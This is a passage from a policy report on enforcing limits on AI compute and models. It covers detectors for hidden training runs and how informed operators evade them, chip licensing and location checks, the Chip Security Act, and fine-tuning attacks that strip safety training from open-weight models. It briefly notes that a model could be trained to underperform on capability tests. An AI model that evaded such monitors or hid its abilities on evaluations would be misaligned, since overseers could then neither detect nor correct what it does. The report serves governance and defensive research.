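| Rahman and Tajdari, telemetry | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% | 43–87% when the operator had studied the detector |
| Kimpson, supply current | One GPU | 188 of 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours | Not tested against an operator who adapts to the detector |
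| Kimpson and colleagues, facility power | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of five-minute periods | 1% of periods | As low as 27% of periods, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

### How well detection holds up

Whichever side adapts last, the operator or the auditor, seems to have the advantage. The 43–87% range comes from the last of five rounds in which Rahman and Tajdari alternately improved the hiding methods and the detector. In that round the operator knew how the detector worked and used a method not in its training data. After training on examples of these methods too, the detector caught them all. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught three unfamiliar hiding methods at least 99% of the time, but it caught a fourth only 48–88% of the time until they added a rule aimed at that method, which raised the figure to at least 98%.

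Rahman and Tajdari call an operator with inside knowledge of the detector a "disaster scenario for governance". Under a treaty, this seems likely to be the normal case, because a state would probably insist on examining any detector before letting it into a data centre, and could then practise evading a copy.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows the facility detector and its settings. Of the eight kinds of hiding they tried, only one defeated the detector in most five-minute periods. Even when that method was at its strongest, the detector still caught at least 87% of runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. The method also required 93% more computing to reach the same training result in a test with a very small model. If that holds for large models, which is uncertain, hiding a training run this way would nearly double its cost.

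But the facility detector looks for large runs. In the main simulation, the hidden run had 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. The simulated innocent data centre contained four small training runs, each with a little over 1%. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that these small runs would not normally trigger the alarm. The diversion in Gloria Z's example is about the size of one of them, so this version of the detector would probably miss it.

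Kimpson's supply-current monitor could detect smaller diversions, because it measures a single GPU and responds to any undeclared work. However, it relies on good recordings of the declared work. If the recordings leave out a legitimate task, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly whenever that task runs. If the operator has corrupted them, the monitor can miss hidden training, so the absence of alarms is not evidence of compliance. Kimpson recommends that the auditor witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and regularly test the monitor with known training.

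Detectors don't always transfer well either. Kimpson tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. One misclassified all of the declared prompt-processing work as training. The other did so only 2.4% of the time but missed one of the hidden training runs completely.

### From one GPU to ten thousand

If each GPU produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have roughly 1,100 an hour, assuming the alarms were independent. Inspectors would have to deal with a new one about every three seconds.

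The real rate could be very different, because Kimpson saw only one alarm and might by chance have seen none or three. By the standard calculation for rare events, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour across the site, at 95% confidence.

The total also combines idle time with time spent generating answers. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm occurred then. It generated answers for only 0.475 hours, about 29 minutes, with no alarms, which is too short to rule out frequent alarms. Kimpson's upper bound while generating answers is 6.3 alarms an hour, or 63,000 an hour across the site, and a commercial data centre would presumably spend much more of its time generating answers.

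Alarms from different GPUs are unlikely to be independent in practice. A software update might change the readings of thousands of GPUs at once and cause many false alarms. But a training run on 100 GPUs should also trigger many alarms together, so an auditor could ignore isolated ones. Kimpson did not test several GPUs at once, so it is unclear how much this would help.

The telemetry classifier has the same problem. Its false-positive rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 300 GPUs at any moment. The facility detector scales much better because it monitors only one meter. With a false-positive rate of 1% per five-minute period, it would raise about three false alarms a day, and the stricter day-long test raised three in 2,000 simulated days. An auditor could reasonably use the building's meter to look for large runs and keep GPU probes for spot checks.

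### Detection is not a gate

None of these methods stops a computation. The GPU monitor reacts after a few seconds, the facility detector may take a day, and a random audit may happen weeks later. Like a log, they can't make a gate impossible to bypass, and they detect a violation too late if the forbidden act is a payment or a dangerous answer.

A limit on training is an easier case, because the violation builds up slowly. A hidden run that needs 116 days has done less than 1% of its work after the first day. If the auditor detects it then and somebody has the power to shut it down, the operator never reaches the threshold. A meter doesn't provide that power, so it has to come from a law, a contract or a treaty.

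Detection can also discourage cheating. Cankaya uses a condition from earlier research: an operator who wants to stay hidden will not cheat if the chance of detection times the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. If cheating is worth €10 million to a company, a penalty of about €11.5 million is enough to remove the incentive when the chance of detection is 87%, but the penalty has to be more than €23 million when the chance is 43%. Imperfect monitoring can therefore deter cheating if the penalties are large and the operator believes they will be imposed.

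That belief depends on being able to show what caused an alarm. A mismatch could result from hidden work, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if cheats can blame a malfunction, and that an agreement will quickly collapse if the auditor treats every malfunction as cheating. The two sides need to agree in advance how an investigation proceeds and ends. Kimpson points to nuclear safeguards, where an anomaly is investigated rather than treated as proof of a violation. Exact recomputation would help, because an operator could no longer blame rounding errors for a mismatch.

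### Sites that nobody declared

All these technical methods need access to a known site, so they miss forbidden work in a building that the operator has not declared.

For subgoal 2B, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on people. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are relatively simple, have precedents and need no new technology. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the site, how loyal they are and how well they lie. National intelligence agencies can search without the other side's consent, but other countries may find it hard to check their findings. Satellite images and public information can supplement these methods, as could location checks built into the chips.

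Large sites are probably hard to keep secret because they need many workers, chips and power connections, but a small site could also perform 10^24 operations. The hidden 1% in Gloria Z's example is equivalent to 100 GPUs, which would reach the threshold in the same 116 days if they were in an undeclared building. At the 1.1 kilowatts per GPU that Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulation, the GPUs would draw about 110 kilowatts, so the building would be unlikely to stand out in satellite images. It would also hold far fewer chips than the thousands for which Baker and colleagues designed their framework. An auditor's best chance of finding the site may be a tip from someone who works there.

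## Could the chip itself refuse unapproved work?

A hundred GPUs in an undeclared building are hard to find, but finding them would matter less if they could not run without permission. Several groups of researchers have proposed chips with this restriction. It would be a type of *hardware-enabled mechanism*, a feature of an AI chip or its enclosure that reports or restricts the chip's use. Because the restriction would be built into the chip, an operator could not escape it by moving the work to another server, unless that server had older chips that lacked it.

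### Licences that run out

O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only while it has a valid licence. A regulator or manufacturer could issue this licence as a short signed file that names one chip and states how much work it may do. The chip contains a public key that can check the signature but cannot produce one. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner loads a new licence. The chip does not need a permanent connection to the issuer.

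The licence could instead expire on a certain date, but then the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. A licence for a fixed number of operations does not need a clock. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, like those in Gloria Z's example, performs about 2.6 × 10^21 in 30 days. A licence for that amount would last a month at full speed and longer if the chip was sometimes idle. The chip needs a counter that can only go up, even after a power cut, or the owner could reset it and use the same licence twice.

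Licences would make smuggled chips much less valuable, because with monthly licences a smuggler's customer would get about a month of use before the chip stopped. But a basic licence doesn't control what the chip runs. Our company could get a licence for its approved payment agent and use the same chip to run a downloaded model with no gate.

The issuer also gains a great deal of power, because it can shut down every licensed chip by refusing renewals. A fault in the issuer's systems could have the same effect.

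### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that can also examine the work. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the proposal, usually called flexHEG. FlexHEG adds two things to an AI chip.

One option is a *guarantee processor*, a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, and some of what happens inside. It can sign statements about the chip's work, encrypt whatever leaves the chip, and block work if someone has given it rules to enforce.

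The other is a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. That circuit has no outside connection, so nobody can trigger it remotely. Current server TEEs have no such enclosure, which is why cheap physical attacks on them work.

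To enforce a limit on training, the guarantee processors on thousands of chips would communicate over authenticated links and add up the operations used to train one model. They could certify that the total was below the limit without revealing the total, or stop the run when it reached the limit. They could also encrypt a model's weights so that only particular flexHEG chips could decrypt them. This would be a more secure form of key release, because the operator could not access the memory.

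The rules arrive as signed firmware updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip should stop working if it misses a required update, perhaps due every three months. This would fix a weakness of ordinary key release, where an old gate can keep enforcing an old rule until someone restarts it.

Whoever approves the updates controls the gate. Petrie and colleagues consider arrangements ranging from approval by the chip's owner alone to approval by a quorum of states. An owner that approves its own updates can loosen the rules whenever it wants. A quorum would prevent one country from doing so, but a few countries might then be able to stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign a required update. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible baseline rules, which could limit that danger.

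Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for an auditor who only wants to verify past work, as long as tampering with many chips could not go unnoticed. To enforce a promise about future work, the enclosure must disable the chip, because an owner who has decided to break the agreement openly will not care about leaving marks. False alarms then become expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand were triggered by mistake each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them annually.

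Even with a perfect enclosure, someone must still write a rule that the guarantee processor can check. The processor could count operations, at least in principle. Petrie and colleagues also suggest stopping a training run when the model scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities, but they acknowledge that a developer could train the model to do badly on the test, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem.

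### How long replacement would take

In April 2025 the complete flexHEG was still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but expected early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be. The one prototype Petrie and Aarne mention is an added component that measures a chip's power use from outside, which is far short of a sealed processor that can block a training run.

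They compare four places to put the gate:

| Location of the gate | Works with existing chips? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI chip or on its circuit board | No | Needs years of work and the manufacturer's help |
| In a separate part fitted later | Yes | The owner may find it easier to detach |
| In the chip's firmware | Possibly | Relies on the security already in the chip, and usually needs the designer's signature |
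| In software on the server's main processor | Yes | Relies on a TEE to show that the owner has not changed it |

For the first option, Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. If work started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Displacement would take longer if growth in computing power slowed.

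"Displace" here means only that the old chips are no longer useful for training the most advanced models. They would still run, so the 100 GPUs in the undeclared building could be ordinary chips bought in 2025. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI.

Retrofitting would be faster. One promising option is to replace the part that connects the chip to the network, which outside firms might be able to do without the chipmaker. A firmware update could be faster still, and Petrie and Aarne think existing chips might accept one that requires periodic authorisation. But an operator that wants to avoid this check has no reason to install the update unless doing so is a condition of getting something it needs, such as technical support or permission to buy more chips.

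### Locating a chip with the speed of light

Most current political effort goes into a more modest feature, which checks what country a chip is in. GPS is precise but vulnerable to false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends measuring communication delays instead, because they are difficult to fake. The paper considers a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap.

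A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this "ping" takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels at about 300,000 km a second, so a round trip of 20 milliseconds means the chip is within 300,000 × 0.020 ÷ 2 = 3,000 km. In optical fibre, light travels at about 200,000 km a second, which reduces the limit to 2,000 km. The lower limit is reasonable for ordinary internet traffic, but a determined owner might use a radio link, whose signals travel nearly as fast as light in a vacuum, so only the 3,000 km limit is certain.

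Suppose the server is in Singapore and a smuggled chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The chip's reply would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, or just over 17 over a perfect radio link. A reply within 20 milliseconds is therefore good evidence that the chip is not in Shenzhen, and a reply within 15 rules Shenzhen out.

Delays make a chip look farther away than it is, never closer. Each extra millisecond, whether from a slow network or from signing the reply, adds 150 km to the strict limit. A chip in Singapore with a poor connection may therefore fail to prove it is there, but a chip in Shenzhen can't pass as one in Singapore by slowing its reply. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be, since it must be within range of all of them.

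This reasoning only establishes the location of whatever device holds the secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an owner with physical access might extract the key from the chip. A cheap computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each GPU by the small physical differences between chips instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

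A location ping also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

A location check prevents unapproved work only if failing it stops the chip. For instance, the issuer of an offline licence could require the chip to pass a location check before each renewal. A chip in Shenzhen would then fail the check and stop working when its licence expired, whereas with location checks alone it would keep running.

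### How much smuggling could location checks catch?

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips would provide as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

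The true number could be very different. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Researchers build statistical models on those cases, but they have to guess how much smuggling nobody has detected. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling was undetected and a million if 90% was.

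Chips are easy to divert because they often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach users. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relies on trade data, tips, intelligence and some visits abroad to enforce export controls.

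For CSET, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed five categories of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

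They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two that passed. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is a strong result about relative cost, but it depends on how well the scenarios represent real smugglers, and it doesn't mean pings would catch most smuggling. Feldgoise says pings have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter. CSET expects them mainly to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, with physical inspections as a follow-up.

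### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress would require location checks for exported AI chips. The first Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the Act's March text, which would give the Commerce Secretary a year after the Act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, sensibly objects that periodic inspections could be announced in advance, so an owner could move incriminating equipment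 before the inspectors arrive.

The requirement covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not restrict an American laboratory using chips in the United States.

The bill's supporters insist that it would not create a gate. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop the chip from working outside a permitted area.) The group, which campaigns on AI safety, says the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause only prevents the Act from requiring them. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

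FDD Action (2026), another supporter, describes a similar clause in the March text that bars the required mechanisms from affecting how the chips function. The March text also requires a study of "enhanced" mechanisms within two years, and gives the Secretary up to two more years to mandate any that seem appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected to the original bill partly because its follow-up study could cover kill switches.

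Supporters then tried to add the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A senior House Republican released the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip export measures in the bill. The bill was not yet law, as the House Rules Committee was due to consider it on 9 December and both chambers still had to hold final votes.

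Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe a duty on businesses to track their chips. They mention no duty to disable them, but neither they nor Techkoll report whether the clause on kill switches survived the negotiations. If it did, the Act would require detection but not a mechanism that blocks unapproved work. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to introduce licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official they cite. Such licences could address the customer who rents a GPU in Singapore, which a ping cannot do.

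### Who wants such chips?

NVIDIA's public slogan, which CAIS Action Fund quotes, is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In private, NVIDIA seems to have been more confident about tracking. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm Foster's account. The company already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country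 a chip is in. A tool for willing customers is much easier to build than one that works against smugglers, so NVIDIA could be right that tracking is possible even if the association is also right that nobody has tested it properly.

The bill's supporters include people who want to slow China's AI development and people who worry about AI safety. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes a conservative case for the bill and praises it for letting companies choose their own method. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

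China's government objects to the export controls and to the idea of chips that send information to Americans. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers its reaction in July 2026 to the plan to put the measures into the defence bill. A year earlier, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Chinese buyers would have even more reason to worry about a chip that needed an American licence. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG designs to be open source partly so that rival states can inspect them.

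Foster plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip can connect. Chips that failed the check would be blocked, which would go further than the current bill, the Chip Security Act, as its supporters describe it.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has tried before to make chips refuse a particular kind of work. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for games, with a limiter that looked for signs of mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the card's mining speed when it found them. Miners had been buying up graphics cards, and NVIDIA wanted more of the cards to reach gamers.

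Within a month, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver (the software that operates the card) that removed the limit on the RTX 3060. The company introduced a revised limiter that spring. In May 2022, about 15 months after the limiter first appeared, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum ended mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

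The miners were in much the same position as an operator with a gated AI chip. They owned the cards, had plenty of time and stood to make money. Once NiceHash had bypassed the limiter, other miners only had to download its software. A tamper-proof enclosure is supposed to stop a bypass from spreading this way by forcing an attacker to open every chip separately, but it does not help if the flaw is in the gate's software.

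The comparison is unfair to the new designs in other respects. NVIDIA built the limiter into a consumer product and did not intend it to withstand governments. The limiter also had to distinguish mining from games, so miners could evade it by disguising their work. An offline licence avoids this problem by blocking all work by default, but a flexHEG rule against certain kinds of training does not, because the guarantee processor has to recognise that training. However, the rewards for cheating are far greater in AI than they were in mining.

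NVIDIA's accidental release is the more worrying precedent, because every chip-based gate needs someone to sign its licences or updates. One mistaken signature could unlock every chip that accepts it. Engineers can prevent a chip from returning to old firmware after an update, but an owner who prefers the faulty version will not install the update. The three-month deadline in the flexHEG design would force that owner to update, but only if the faulty version still enforced the deadline.

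## What can be enforced once a model's weights are public?

A chip that required a licence would restrict every model that ran on it, including models that anyone can download. Most chips in use today don't require one, so the only restrictions on an operator with a downloaded model are those built into the model.

### Why a gate does not travel with the weights

Weights do nothing until a program loads them, and the operator chooses the program. A developer could publish its model with a gate, such as a filter that checks every answer, but the operator can load the weights in a program without one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 16 unsolved problems, describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Key release cannot help, because the developer has already published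 an unencrypted copy.

Publication is also permanent. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because the copies are on other people's machines. The developer of an open-weight model also loses the power to monitor its use and ban users, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

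A restriction on an open-weight model therefore lasts only if it is part of the weights, which limits the rules it can express. Training can leave a model without the knowledge to make a pathogen, but the weights do not record whether a manager has approved a payment of €24,000, so they cannot by themselves enforce a rule that depends on that approval. The payment gate still works because the bank requires a valid credential, whichever model proposed the payment.

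### How far behind are the open models?

Open-weight models are about three to ten months behind closed ones, depending on the estimate. An operator who avoids a gated model therefore gives up less capability than if the gap were years.

Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that, between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating how hard each benchmark is, then finding the level of ability that best predicts all of a model's results.

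The gap in cybersecurity is wider. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Open models are roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

Part of the difference comes from what the benchmarks test. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, but scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that none of them covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The blogger considers Kimi K3 comparable to leading American models at coding, but it did much worse in cybersecurity tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network,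 while the best American models completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Private benchmarks probably show a larger gap because developers can train on public questions or very similar ones. But private benchmarks may somewhat overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score.

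The estimated lag also depends on how scores are converted into months and which index is used. Using Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months by comparing it with the closest American models, and 6.1 months by comparing trend lines. On a different index, which gives more weight to agents and short coding tasks, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind its nearest rivals.

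All these figures measure how long ago closed models had the ability that open ones have now. A regulator who restricts access to today's best closed model needs a forecast of how long open models will take to match it. Based on trend lines by the blogger scaling01, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview roughly 9 to 14 months after its launch in April 2026. scaling01 also suspects that American companies are holding back stronger models, in which case the measured gap understates the real one.

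More recent estimates of the lag are mostly shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap on Epoch AI's index at five points on 1 September, and notes that it resets with every round of releases. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Three to seven months seems a fair estimate for most skills, with up to ten months on tests that developers can't prepare for.

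Models that far behind can still do serious damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### Training a model to resist change

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. But anyone with the weights can teach the model to comply by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on different examples. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that keep their restrictions through later training.

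*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) examines fifteen such defences and sorts them by how they are meant to hinder the attacker. *Anchoring* defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. *Self-destruction* defences let the model learn it, but are meant to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a harmful model that is not much use.

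Several defences of both kinds rehearse an attack during training. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

ordinary training loss(θ) + λ × penalty(θ′)

θ′ stands for the weights after a short simulated attack on θ, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In an anchoring defence, the penalty is high if the attacked model has become harmful; in a self-destruction defence, it is high if the attacked model still works well. If the simulated attack lasts 100 steps, the formula rewards protection at step 100 but does not directly reward it at step 1,000.

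Other defences have similar limits. Some protect the model only against small changes to its weights, some scramble its internal response to harmful text, and some make it less capable if it learns harmful behaviour. Zloczower and colleagues predicted that longer training would gradually weaken all three kinds.

They tested six of the fifteen defenses on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples, repeated three times, for 3,375 steps. They attacked each combination of defense and model at three training speeds, which made 72 attacks on defended models. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for a harmful request.

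All 72 models were more harmful by the end of training than at release, with an average increase of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest training speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most of the runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, at about the same time as in the undefended model, so the defences often did little to delay it.

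The averages hide some variation, as these four results at the highest training speed show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

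The attack on Vaccine fully succeeded, making the model both more harmful and more capable. VAA on Qwen3 did better, because the attacker ended up with a much weaker model. VAA on Zephyr was the only defense that clearly worked, but it lowered the model's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 even before any attack. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much ability, and few users would choose it.

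Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful examples, on models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. They also stopped after three passes, and VAA might have failed on Zephyr with more.

### The modifier chooses the budget

A developer must choose a defence before publishing the weights. Anyone who wants to modify the model can then study it and decide how long to train it. If the developer prepared for attacks of 1,000 training steps, that person can use 10,000. The developer cannot respond with a stronger defence, because the old version is already public.

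This is why Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and think a defence can at most make the work hard enough. A defence that raised the cost of removing a safeguard from €500 to €50,000 would still deter most individuals and many small criminal groups.

But only one person has to remove the safeguard. That person can then publish the modified weights for everyone else to download for free. People have already shared thousands of open-weight text models that they fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, according to the survey. The bypass of NVIDIA's mining limiter spread in the same way. It therefore makes sense to judge a defence by whether the most motivated modifier has the resources to break it, as well as whether a typical user does.

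Sometimes a model's safeguards fail even though no one has modified it. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in their tests. AISI also found that refusals barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The other approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Anyone who wants to restore that knowledge has to teach the model the subject, which should take more data and expertise than teaching it to stop refusing.

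Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training, but also removed many harmless documents. They conclude from this and other studies that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and less well on narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and one attempt for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering out hacking knowledge is especially awkward because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

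Filtering also doesn't stop an operator who has the removed documents from including them with a question, which requires no change to the model.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They trained the filtered and unfiltered versions on biology questions for 293 updates, in three runs each. The unfiltered model then answered 68.9% of the training questions correctly and the filtered one 58.5%, so filtering seemed to have slowed relearning.

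The researchers then prepared the filtered model with a step that took little computation, needed no extra data and left its answers unchanged. After the same 293 updates, it scored 69.3%. A similar step reversed the ranking by slowing the unfiltered model, which then needed 225 updates to reach 60%, while the filtered model in its original form needed 150. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance came from the form in which the developers happened to store the weights.

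That result seriously weakens the claim that filtering makes a model resist tampering, but it may not account for the whole effect. On questions left out of the training, the prepared filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. With only three runs and a spread of up to five points, that difference could be due to chance or to some remaining protection. The test also used only one, fairly small model.

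Rosati and colleagues support the experiment with a mathematical argument. One might hope to prove that a model is safe by showing that it contains no information about a dangerous subject. They show that this would not be enough, using a model with a single adjustable number, a:

- The input x is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is x. The model's answer is a × x.
- At release a = 0, so the model always answers 0. Its answers reveal nothing about the correct one.
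- The training error is ½(a − 1)². At a = 0 its slope is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1.
- The model now answers x, which is always correct.

A model can therefore contain no information about a subject and still learn it in one step. Language models are vastly more complicated and might not relearn biology so easily, but the example shows that an inspector can't certify a model as tamper-resistant just by checking what information it contains at release. A guarantee would also need a limit on how fast later training could make progress. Rosati and colleagues still think filtering can be useful, and a model will continue to lack the filtered information if its operator never retrains it.

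### Who can run the largest models?

A defender of gates could reply that public weights matter less than they seem to, because the best open models are too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026). vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X GPUs. According to the guide, the model barely fits in a single eight-GPU B300 server and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for heavy commercial use.

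Our company is unlikely to have such a machine in its server room, but it could rent one. The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 GPUs at $64 an hour, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. An eight-hour working day would cost $512, which is too much for a hobbyist to spend every day but trivial for a bank, a criminal gang or a state. However, renting would again make our company dependent on a provider that could refuse service.

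The need for a large machine is also temporary. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

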